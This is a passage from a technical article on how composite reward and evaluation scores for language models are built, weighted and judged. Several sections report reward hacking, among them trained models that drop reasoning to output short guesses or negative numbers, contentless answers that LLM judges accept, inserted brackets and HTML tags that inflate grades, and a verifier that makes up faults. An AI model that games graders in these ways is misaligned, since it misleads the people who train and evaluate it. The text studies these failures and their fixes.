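The damage was smaller in other conditions. DeepSeek-Math-7B improved from an accuracy of only 8.49 to 15.87 with equal weights. When Yuan and colleagues trained the Qwen model with two other algorithms, equal weights left its accuracy at 54.34 with PPO and 52.54 with GDPO, so the harm done by the same weights can vary greatly depending on how the algorithm uses the score.

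The problem also appeared outside mathematics. In a test of long answers with citations, equal weights on correctness and citation quality raised the citation score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 38.87 to 71.71 on one dataset, while correctness fell from 21.67 to 14.83. In one such response, printed by Yuan and colleagues, the model cited a text that named Rob Davies, the person the question asked for, and fluently described his government department but never gave his name.

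### Weights that adapt

Their remedy is to recalculate the weights during training. For each reward i, the method keeps a running average μᵢ, a running standard deviation σᵢ and the latest change in the average, Δᵢ. It combines them into a priority:

Uᵢ = softplus(k_s × (μ̄ − μᵢ)) × (1 + λ × σᵢ/μᵢ) × softplus(−k_p × Δᵢ)

Here μ̄ is the mean of the running averages, and softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) is close to 0 for very negative x and close to x for large x. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The first factor is large when a reward lags behind the others, the second is large when it varies a lot relative to its average, and the third is large when it is stagnating or falling. With K rewards, each weight is wᵢ = K × Uᵢ / ΣUⱼ, so the weights average 1.

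Suppose the model has settled on wrong answers in good format, averaging 0.10 for accuracy and 0.95 each for format and length. With this experiment's settings (k_s = k_p = 5 and λ = 1), no recent change, and the standard deviations of all-or-nothing rewards, the priority is about 8.0 for accuracy and 0.19 for each of the others. The weights become 2.87, 0.07 and 0.07. A short wrong answer in perfect format, which used to earn 2 points, now earns 0.13.

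These weights depend on how the rewards behave, not on how much they matter. If accuracy and length were at 0.95 and format at 0.10, the same calculation would give format the weight of 2.87. A faulty check that fails nearly every output would also get most of the weight. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not validate the rewards. It does let a designer express a preference, by multiplying each priority by a fixed number. Favouring accuracy in the ratio 1.5 to 0.75 to 0.75 led to an accuracy of 60.19, about the same as the 60.72 without a preference. The changing weights also make the training curve harder to read, because a reward of 1.5 can represent quite different outputs at step 50 and at step 500.

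The evidence for the method is encouraging but limited. The main results come from single runs. Yuan and colleagues tried twelve combinations of settings on the Qwen model, and the default had the highest accuracy, 60.72. The lowest, 54.45, beat every fixed weighting they tried with the same algorithm but did not beat the untrained model. If they chose the default after seeing these test results, 60.72 probably overstates the method's accuracy. AIME contributes a third of the average and has only 30 different problems, so a single problem is worth more than three points of the AIME score.

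### Stated weight and actual influence

Weights can also mislead the readers of a ranking, who may assume that a component with a weight of 0.2 determines a fifth of the result. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, found that weights hardly ever match actual influence. They define the influence Sᵢ of a component as the share of the variance in the final score that would disappear, on average, if that component were held fixed. Where the relationship is linear, this is the squared correlation between the component and the score. If the components are also uncorrelated with each other, it is

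Sᵢ = wᵢ²σᵢ² / Σ wⱼ²σⱼ²

where σᵢ is the component's standard deviation across the systems in the ranking.

A benchmark might give structure a weight of 0.8 and meaning a weight of 0.2. If nearly all the systems produce good structure, their structure scores might have a standard deviation of only 0.02, while their meaning scores have one of 0.10. For structure, w²σ² is 0.64 × 0.0004 = 0.000256, and for meaning it is 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004. Meaning therefore has 61 per cent of the influence and structure 39 per cent, even though structure has four times the weight.

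If structure and meaning scores have a correlation of 0.5, so that systems good at one tend to be good at the other, the influence of structure rises to 69 per cent and that of meaning to 80 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent because each component now carries information about the other.

Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the effect of correlation with a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. All three measures have the same variance, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. Publications then have an influence of 0.23 and the other two 0.66 each, so publications count for about a third as much as teaching. Real rankings have similar discrepancies. In the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, recruiters' opinion had a weight of 0.10 and an influence of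 0.54, while the teacher-student ratio had twice the weight and an influence of 0.20.

A component's influence depends on which systems are being compared and shrinks when they all do equally well on it, while the exchange rate between components stays the same. In the benchmark above, structure does little to separate the current systems, but a new system with a structure score 0.1 lower would still lose 0.08, and it would need 0.4 more on meaning to make that up. A component with little influence on today's ranking can therefore still dominate the training of a model that starts out bad at it.

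The weights also made little difference in a third experiment by Yuan and colleagues, on open-ended requests. The Qwen model averaged 78.92 with equal weights and 79.50 with adaptive weights. Correlation may also explain this result, because the three rewards, for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, came from the same learned grader and mostly rose together.

A designer who wants influence to match the stated weights can divide each component by its standard deviation, which removes the effect of unequal variances but not of correlation. Paruolo and colleagues also show how to calculate the weights that would produce a desired pattern of influence, assuming linear relationships. Only one set of weights does this, and in most of the rankings they studied, it included negative weights, which would punish improvement. In those rankings, no sensible weights could give the components the influence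 that the designers had announced.

Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, extended the method to curved relationships and split each component's influence on the final score into two parts. To measure the first part, they predict the component from all the others and calculate how much of the final score the prediction error explains. The rest of the influence comes from the component's correlation with the others. If correlation accounts for nearly all of the influence, changing the component's weight may hardly affect the score. If the correlated part is negative, the component counteracts the others, and Becker and colleagues regard this as a design flaw. In an earlier case of this kind, analysts concluded that the indicators should be shown side by side rather than added together.

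### How designers justify their weights

*CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020), an early composite score for computer-written code, is rare in that its designers tested several sets of weights against human judgement. It compares a program with a reference solution in four ways. The first is BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, which measures the overlap of short sequences of words and symbols. The second is a version of BLEU that gives the programming language's keywords five times the weight of other words. The third compares the programs' grammatical structure, and the fourth compares their data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others.

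The parts catch different errors. In one example, a function that should return the mean of a list returns the wrong variable. It scores 95.47 out of 100 on BLEU and 100 on the structural part, and only the data-flow score reflects the mistake. But the total is a plain weighted sum of the four parts, so no single part can fail a program. Another example has the wrong return type, an undeclared variable and a missing closing brace. It could not run, but its partial scores of 75.43, 74.91, 61.90 and 66.67, weighted equally, give it a total of 69.73.

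Ren and colleagues began with equal weights and then tried seven combinations, shifting weight step by step from the two word-based parts to structure and data flow. They judged each combination by how well its scores correlated with ratings from ten programmers, and settled on 0.1 for each word-based part and 0.4 each for structure and data flow.

| Correlation with human ratings | Writing code from a description | Translating code | Fixing bugs |
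|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU alone | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| Structure alone | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| Data flow alone | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| CodeBLEU, chosen weights | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.980 |

The chosen weights improve the correlation by at most 0.005. Structure alone does better than the composite on two of the three tasks, and data flow alone does better on the third. Each correlation is based on the average scores of only three or four systems, so almost any measure that ranks them correctly will correlate strongly. Ren and colleagues also chose the weights on the same data they used to report the result. They found that weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 did better for fixing bugs (0.984), but recommended a single set for general use. The experiment supports measuring more than shared words, but it can't show that a weight of 0.4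 is better than 0.3. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) called for further assessment of CodeBLEU because it had been compared only with BLEU and exact matching.

Many designers give less justification for their weights. *StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,035 tasks that require output in a particular format. For text formats such as JSON, the score is 0.2 × syntax + 0.8 × keywords, where syntax is 1 if the file parses and keywords is the share of expected elements present. For formats that produce an image or a web page, the score is 0.2 × syntax + 0.1 × keywords + 0.7 × visual, where a model determines the visual score by checking the result against a list of questions and answers. The description of the scoring gives no reason for these weights.

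Jiang and colleagues tested the visual component. Human reviewers judged 89 per cent of 397 sampled questions fair, and the judge model got 98 per cent of the fair ones right. These results are evidence that the component works, but not that its weight should be 0.7.

Under the formula, every JSON file that parses earns 0.2 for syntax, and an empty one earns nothing more. The syntax component therefore separates valid files from invalid ones but doesn't affect the ranking among valid files. In Jiang and colleagues' JSON example, all five keywords are names or positions of fields, such as the title or the first author's name, so a file with every field in place and nonsense in each would score 1.

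Averaging over tasks in a benchmark adds another set of weights. The overall StructEval score is the plain mean of four group scores, but one group has 250 tasks and another has 700, so each task in the smaller group counts 2.8 times as much as one in the larger. GPT-4o leads o1-mini on this mean by 76.0 to 75.6. If every task counted equally, o1-mini would lead by 73.8 to 73.2.

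## The semantic factor

The semantic factor m can lower the score of a well-formed file with little meaningful content only if the evaluator can measure meaning. Most evaluators compare the output with a reference text, check its claims against a source, or ask a language model to grade it.

### Comparing two texts

Overlap measures score an output from 0 to 1 by how many words or characters it shares with a reference text. ROUGE-L, which *LambdaPO* (2026) uses as a "semantic" reward for mathematical reasoning, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that series by the length of each text and takes the harmonic mean of the two results. If the reference is "withhold the study drug", the output "administer the study drug" shares three of its four words and scores 0.75, although it means the opposite. "Do not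 give the medicine being tested" means much the same as the reference but scores 0.18.

Overlap is also easy to inflate if the measure ignores surplus text. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques and rewarded for the share of a human critic's points that it reproduced. It began to produce far too many critiques, so its reward rose while its benchmark results fell. When the measure also penalized surplus points, the model eventually learned to repeat identical critiques.

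Embedding similarity avoids the dependence on exact words. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar content point in similar directions. The evaluator then calculates the cosine of the angle between the vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, but few pairs of texts score near 0. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), unrelated passages scored about 0.30 to 0.40. BERTScore, a variant, compares the vectors of individual tokens instead of whole texts. Both measures respond to topic as well as meaning. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) gives the example of "New York City" and "Los Angeles", which have similar embeddings but are different answers. In the paper's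 tests, a simple word-overlap score worked better than either embedding measure.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a program that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning, and flags rewrites that score below 0.60. One rewrite told staff to administer a study drug to patients with chest tightness instead of withholding it. It scored 0.96, so using that score as a semantic factor would have lowered the output's score by 4 per cent. All 56 rewrites that changed the meaning scored at least 0.83, so the program flagged none of them. The 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, so a different threshold would hardly have helped. Frias explains that people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it in new words, so similarly worded instructions can have opposite meanings. The best two of nine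 embedding set-ups distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both had the same overlap with the original. The test sets were small, with ten pairs for each condition.

### Checking claims against a source

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which a language model splits the output into individual claims and a similarity search finds the source passage closest to each one. The entailment model then estimates the probability that each claim follows from its passage, and the mean over all claims can serve as m. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) adds a deduction for contradictions anywhere in the source, so a claim with 0.9 support in one passage and 0.8 contradiction in another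 scores 0.1.

This method should catch the reversed drug instruction, but it misses omissions. An invoice file containing only one correct value gets m = 1 because its only claim is true, so the score also needs a coverage component. Errors can also arise when the language model splits the text or the search picks the wrong passage. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) lists further weaknesses, including a loss of accuracy on text from unfamiliar fields. Frias found a large drop of this kind. An entailment model scored 0.83 at separating faithful from unfaithful rewrites in one set, but 0.53 on a second set written separately, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

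### Asking a judge

An LLM judge reads the output, a rubric (a list of criteria) and often a source or reference answer. It returns either a single grade or a verdict on each criterion, and in the second case a program adds up the verdicts. A judge can in principle handle paraphrases, reversals and omissions, so the main question is how reliable it is.

Recent judges agree with people fairly well on single criteria. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three language models with three financial analysts on 4,052 judgements about reports. The models agreed with the analysts at κ = 0.69, slightly better than the analysts agreed with each other (0.62). *LexRubric* (2026) reports 0.59 between its judge and legal experts. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 0.76 for a judge that supplied a training reward, although two of the paper's own researchers provided the human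 verdicts.

A judge can repeat the same mistake, so consistent verdicts are not necessarily correct. When *SWE Atlas* (2026) ran its judge five times on the same answers, all five verdicts matched on 99.2 per cent of items. Using several judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. The review also cites a judge of mathematical answers that accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewriting a rubric more clearly, without human grades to guide the changes, made judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

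Agreement figures can also fail to show how strict a judge is. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade 977 practice essays for ENEM, the Brazilian school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human grades were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but Llama 3.3 70B graded 30 points above the human average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 189 points below it. A constant difference of this kind has no effect on correlation but changes a product like m × B.

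### When a judge uses only part of its scale

Multiplying by m lets meaning affect the whole score, but the size of the effect depends on the range of values that m actually takes. Suppose a judge's grades run only from 0.75 to 0.95, while B runs from 0.2 to 1. Going from the worst meaning to the best multiplies the score by 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27, while going from the worst structure to the best multiplies it by 5. Meaning then has little effect on the score, even though the formula appears to treat m and B equally.

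In the running example, suppose the judge squeezes the full range of m into this band, so that it reports 0.75 + 0.2m.

| Output | B | True m | S with true m | Judge's m | S with judge's m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, nearly complete | 0.89 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| B, hollow | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| D, incomplete but correct | 0.57 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The judge ranks the three outputs correctly by meaning, but the hollow file now scores far higher than the correct one and almost as high as A.

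Judges do behave this way, though not always. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges crowded their grades towards the middle. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 law essays either 3.5 or 7.5, on a scale with half-point steps. Sunkavalli tested for compression on four sets of English essays, using two independent human raters to rule out a statistical artefact. Compression was clear in two sets and absent in the third. In the fourth, the judges spread their grades too widely.

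One remedy is to stretch the range. If a judge's grades run from a low end a to a high end b, the evaluator can use

m′ = (m − a) / (b − a)

and clip the result to between 0 and 1. With a = 0.75 and b = 0.95, this restores the true values in the table. It also multiplies every error by 1/(b − a), here 5, so a wobble of 0.02 in the judge's grade becomes 0.10 in m′. The two ends are themselves estimates from a sample of outputs. As training changes the outputs, more of them may fall beyond an end, where clipping makes them all equal. An output at the bottom end gets m′ = 0 and loses its whole score, so a poor choice of a creates a gate that nobody planned.

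*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) rescaled BERTScore using the 5th and 95th percentiles of 240,000 candidate outputs, so that a few unusual outputs wouldn't set the ends of the range. The model trained on this reward still did slightly worse at preserving both the gist and the details of a text, because rescaling cannot fix a score that measures the wrong thing. Designers using embeddings can also subtract the similarity that unrelated texts would have, then rescale. If that baseline were 0.35, the score for the reversed drug instruction would drop only from 0.96 to 0.94.

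Human grades make the ends more reliable. Sunkavalli calibrated each judge on 100 human-graded essays. Correcting for strictness alone reduced the average judge's typical error from 191 points to 160, and also adjusting the spread reduced it to 154. Most of the error remained because judges also disagree with people about individual essays, which no single correction applied to every essay can fix.

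Rescaling grades in code is safer than asking the judge for an unusual range. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen scales and converted every grade to a range of 0 to 100. Of the grades on the other twelve scales, 14.2 per cent differed by more than 10 points from those on a scale of 0 to 5. In a further test, 16 per cent of grades moved by more than 10 points on a scale from 6 to 7, and 81.5 per cent did on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. The judge may treat the round number 7 as full marks, which converts to only 80 out of 100 on the scale from 6.2 to 7.2.

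The other remedy is a threshold. If m counts as 1 from 0.85 upwards and 0 below, the three outputs in the table score 0.89, 0 and 0.57. The judge then only has to place each output on the correct side of the threshold. But the score no longer distinguishes a mostly accurate output from a fully accurate one, and an error of 0.02 near the threshold can reduce an output's score to 0, as with the Structured Output Benchmark's coverage gate. Sunkavalli measured how often such errors happen with a pass mark of 600. Amazon's Nova Lite, a strict judge, failed 56 per cent of all the essays when human graders had passed them. Calibration cut that to 10 per cent, but another 16 per cent then passed when they should have failed, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

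### How a judge's error carries through

Since S = G × m × B, an error of e in m changes S by e × B, which is a fraction e/m of the score. An error of 0.1 therefore changes S by 12.5 per cent if m should be 0.8, and by a third if m should be 0.3. With B = 0.9, a judge that reports 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the score from 0.72 to 0.63, and even perfect structure would raise it only to 0.70. Multiplying by m gives meaning more influence on the score, but it also increases the effect of the judge's errors. If meaning were instead a component with a weight of 0.2, the same error of 0.1 would change the score by 0.02 rather than 0.09.

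*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) found a mean error of 0.09 on rubric items worth up to 2 points, or 0.045 on a scale of 0 to 1. At m = 0.8, an error of 0.045 moves S by 5.6 per cent. In the most common disagreement, the judge gave full marks where the experts gave half.

Averaging repeated grades reduces random error but not bias. Sunkavalli found that one or two calls were enough to make a judge's grades quite reproducible, but the grades were still less accurate than a second human rater's on three of the four English essay sets. Bias does not affect a ranking if it lowers every m by the same percentage, but it does if the judge changes partway through. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6, grades for the same essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000. For a system with m = 0.8, an equivalent fall would lower its score by about 17 per cent even though its work had not changed.

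### A reward with a second judge

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a reward built almost entirely on semantic judgements to train a model that writes mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had the model write a proof Y followed by its own assessment Z of that proof. The reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z), where R_Z = R_score × R_meta

R_format is a gate that checks whether both parts follow the required format. R_Y is the grade that a second model, the verifier, gives the proof: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. R_score is 1 minus the difference between the verifier's grade and the one the model gave itself. R_meta is the grade for the written assessment, based partly on whether the faults it names are real. R_meta multiplies R_score, so it acts as a semantic factor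 inside one component.

| Proof | Self-assessment | R_Y | R_Z | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | Names them and gives 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Fatally flawed | Names the flaws and gives 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | Gives 0 but invents the flaws | 0 | 0 | 0 |

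Suppose a proof is either correct, with probability p, or fatally flawed. Claiming that it is correct scores p on average. Calling it flawed scores at most 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p) on average, which is higher than p when p is below a half. The model therefore maximizes its score by claiming success only when success is more likely than not. Deliberately writing a bad proof and admitting that it is flawed doesn't help, because that scores 0.24, while an honest attempt with the same admission can score 0.24 + 0.52p.

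All of this depends on the verifier. Shao and colleagues first trained it on proofs that experts had graded, with a reward of R_format × R_score. Under this reward, the verifier could earn full marks on a flawed proof by giving the right grade and making up the faults. They had experts grade the verifier's written analyses too, and trained a third model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. The verifier's reward became R_format × R_score × R_meta, so a correct grade with invented faults earns nothing. The extra check is feasible because confirming a fault that someone has pointed out is easier than finding one. If the verifier overlooks a real fault, the penalty still has to come from R_score.

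With the added factor, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also supplied the reward, so the gain may partly reflect analyses that score well without being better. Expert grading of the final proofs is better evidence for the whole system. The experts found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, after a search that used a great deal of computing power. Shao and colleagues did not explain why they chose 0.76 and 0.24.

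### Answers without content

A judge that agrees with people on ordinary answers can still fail badly on strange ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only a few words announcing a solution, which the judge kept marking as correct. They then tested judges on five sets of questions, giving them the correct answers alongside ten answers without content, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase.

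| Judge | Content-free answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to check answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with content-free examples added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B accepted two-thirds of these empty answers, but its agreement with human graders on ordinary answers was κ = 0.88, so measuring that agreement would not have revealed the problem.

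The last two rows show the fix. Zhao and colleagues generated solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as incorrect. They then trained the small Qwen model on these examples and 160,000 ordinary graded answers. The ordinary examples alone reduced the average from 12.6 to 1.1 per cent, and adding the new ones removed most of the remainder. Agreement with human graders stayed about the same, at 0.90 compared with 0.91.

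Simpler fixes were unreliable. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts raised the small Qwen model's average from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent. Hiding the question, so that the judge saw only the response and the correct answer, lowered the large Qwen model's rate from 87.6 per cent to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent on general questions, where a judge often needs to see the question.

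These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist the same ten answers, but an optimiser can look for others. *Checking the Checkers* describes a later attack that searched each judge's own likely outputs for misleading tokens. It got more than 90 per cent of wrong answers accepted in 22 of 24 tests, although more realistic versions were much less successful. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained on a small judge's grades began adding extra brackets and HTML tags, which raised its grades while its accuracy stopped improving.

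The other parts of a composite score provide some protection. An invoice file that contains only a colon fails the parser, so the judge's score doesn't matter. But a file with every field in place and no meaningful content passes the gate with a perfect B, so only the judge can catch it.

### Character overlap behind a gate

Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work in Swahili*, left judges and embeddings out of their reward altogether. They trained models to solve school mathematics problems and explain the steps in Swahili, with the reward

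R = G × (0.25 × overlap + 0.50 × exact match)

The gate requires a minimum length, separate marked sections for the reasoning and the answer, and at least one equation in the reasoning. The overlap term is ChrF++, which compares short runs of characters in the reasoning with those in a Swahili reference solution. Exact match is 1 if the final number is right. Lundin and colleagues considered a learned measure of translation quality, but feared that the model would find texts that scored well without being good. They also wanted separate terms for the language and the correct answer, and a learned measure might have mixed the two.

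This design does not check whether the reasoning makes sense. A wrong number in the middle of a solution changes only a few characters, while a valid solution by another route may share little text with the reference. The exact match tests the meaning of the final answer only, so the method suits tasks where a program can recognise a correct result. The explanations may also be somewhat worse. In *Shaping Explanations* (2025), three LLM judges preferred explanations from a model trained with an embedding reward to those from one trained on ROUGE. The difference was 47 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 57 per cent of comparisons.

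The larger Swahili model solved 79.2 per cent of 250 test problems. GPT-4o solved 68.0 per cent with the same prompt, partly because the strict scorer marked answers such as "$18" wrong when the expected answer was "18". Lundin and colleagues did not train a version with a different reward, so the effect of the overlap term is unknown. Two of the researchers, both native speakers, compared the two models' solutions to 54 problems without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred GPT-4o's overall, though they often disagreed with each other. When they preferred the Swahili model, the most common reason was its better Swahili. They usually chose GPT-4o for its clearer explanations or better reasoning, which the Swahili model's reward did not measure.

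## Adding, gating and multiplying when a model is trained on the score

Many of the training runs described so far compare several outputs for the same prompt. The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), rescales the differences between the outputs' scores before updating the model. This rescaling can cancel the effect of a weight or semantic factor in the score.

### How group scaling cancels a weight

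GRPO calculates an output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation (see the section on gates). Because of the division, a group with small differences in reward has as much effect on training as a group with large ones.

Suppose a correct answer earns 0.9, a short answer earns 0.1, and the model writes eight answers to each prompt. The table gives the advantage of each kind of answer in three groups.

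| Group of eight | Correct, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct and long, 6 wrong and long | +1.73 | | −0.58 |
| 2 wrong and short, 6 wrong and long | | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 correct and long, 2 wrong and short, 5 wrong and long | +2.62 | −0.13 | −0.47 |

In the second group, the mean reward is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so a short wrong answer gets an advantage of (0.1 − 0.025) / 0.043, or 1.73, exactly the same as a correct answer in the first group. The small weight works as intended only in the third group, where a correct answer raises the mean and the short wrong answers end up slightly below it. In general, if the rewards in a group of n take only two values and K outputs have the higher one, each of those K outputs gets an advantage of √((n − K)/K), however small the gap.

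On hard problems, most groups contain no correct answer. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on difficult mathematics. Before training, the model solved only 7.6 per cent of the test problems within four attempts. At that rate, at least 85 per cent of groups of eight would contain no correct answer, and in those groups a reward for brevity would have its full effect, whatever its weight.

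The same arithmetic applies to the semantic factor, m. If every file in a group has m = 0.3, each score is 0.3 × B, and the 0.3 cancels in the division. The files are then compared on structure alone, so multiplying by m affects training only where m differs within a group.

Dr. GRPO, a variant, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. A short wrong answer in the second group then gets an advantage of 0.075, compared with 0.675 for a correct answer in the first group, so the advantages still reflect the component weights.

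### An easy reward and a hard one

Li and colleagues analysed a simple model of training with two rewards, each either 1 or 0. The primary reward is for what the designer mainly wants, such as a correct answer, and the auxiliary reward is for an extra, such as brevity. The trained system can choose between three actions:

- Doing nothing useful earns neither reward.
- A shortcut always earns the auxiliary reward, and also earns the primary reward with probability η.
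- A serious attempt earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ measures how often a serious attempt succeeds when it does not earn both. If the designer adds the rewards, the shortcut earns 1 + η on average and the serious attempt earns 2η + (1 − η)ρ. The shortcut is ahead by (1 − η)(1 − ρ), which is positive whenever both probabilities are below 1. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, for example, it earns 1.10 and the serious attempt earns 1.01.

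Their first theorem covers any symmetric rule, meaning one whose result stays the same if the two rewards swap places. The result must also never fall when either reward rises, and must be higher for one reward than for none. If η and ρ are below 1, GRPO with such a rule drives the probability of the shortcut towards 1 from any starting point, even if the system initially prefers serious attempts. The proof uses the average update at each step and leaves out the randomness of real samples.

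The theorem assumes η and ρ are fixed, but in real training the system can get better at the task or learn to solve problems briefly. The theorem also puts no limit on how long the shortcut needs to take over, which in one of the numerical examples was a million updates. Whether the result counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer values. If the true value of an output is w_P for the primary goal plus w_A for the extra, the serious attempt is better only when ρ × w_P is greater than w_A. A designer who cared equally about both goals would therefore have no reason to object to the shortcut.

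Lowering the weight of the auxiliary reward breaks the symmetry, but may not stop the shortcut from winning. For incompatible rewards (η = 0), Li and colleagues calculated how large the auxiliary weight could be, as a share of the primary weight, before the shortcut won. The limit was 0.88 at ρ = 0.7. At ρ = 0.5 it was 0.52 or 0.29, depending on the starting point. At ρ = 0.2, the shortcut won even at a thousandth of the primary weight. Without the division by the standard deviation, the limit is simply ρ. Even then, no fixed weight is safe for every prompt, because a training set usually includes some problems that the model almost never solves.

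### A gate that still pays for plain correctness

Instead of a smaller weight, Li and colleagues propose an asymmetric rule:

R = R_P × (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

R_P is the primary reward, R_A is the auxiliary reward, and λ sets the size of the bonus for earning the auxiliary reward. A wrong answer earns 0 even if it is short. A correct answer earns 1/(1 + λ) without the auxiliary reward and 1 with it. With λ = 1, the value in their main experiments, a correct answer earns 0.5 or 1. In the general formula, R_P is the gate on a weighted sum that includes a constant component, which every correct answer earns.

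A second theorem shows that GRPO with this reward settles on the serious attempt from any starting point, for any positive λ, provided that ρ > 0 and η < 1. A short wrong answer now always has the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage is never positive.

The full method, trust-anchored gating, also includes a test for choosing the primary reward, or anchor. Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and measure how far its outputs move from those of the original model. The reward that causes the smallest shift becomes the anchor, on the theory that exploiting a weak reward tends to produce unusual text. Correctness caused the smaller shift in all eight comparisons, and the auxiliary reward's shift was 2.8 to 23 times as large. A designer who already knows which reward matters most can skip the test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small shift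 does not prove that a reward measures the right thing.

### What happened in training

In their main experiments, they trained two small Qwen models for 500 steps, with responses limited to 512 tokens. The primary reward was for a correct final answer. In one setting, the auxiliary reward was for responses under 200 tokens. In the other, it was for a negative final answer, to imitate a flaw in an automatic grader. Only about 5 per cent of the correct answers were negative. The table gives pass@4, the share of 1,498 test problems that the model solved in at least one of four attempts. The last column gives the average response length of Qwen3-4B in the brevity setting.

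| Reward rule | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | Tokens (4B, brevity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.140 | 497 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.481 | 310 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 0.041 | 0.138 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.616 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 9 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 0.051 | 0.142 | 0.387 | 9 |
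| Asymmetric gate | 0.581 | 0.632 | 0.453 | 0.494 | 175 |

Trained with the equal sum and the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B stopped reasoning and wrote only a guessed number. It was right 20.7 per cent of the time with one attempt and only 22.0 per cent with four, so it seems to have repeated nearly the same guess. It still scored better than the untrained model, probably because the untrained model usually ran out of space before it reached an answer.

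An auxiliary reward weight of 0.1 did almost no harm in one of the four cases but severe harm in the other three. Li and colleagues also tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for negative answers on the smaller model. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but in every run the model ended up giving almost all negative answers. Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, where it also collapsed, so the experiments don't show whether a small weight would have worked without the division.

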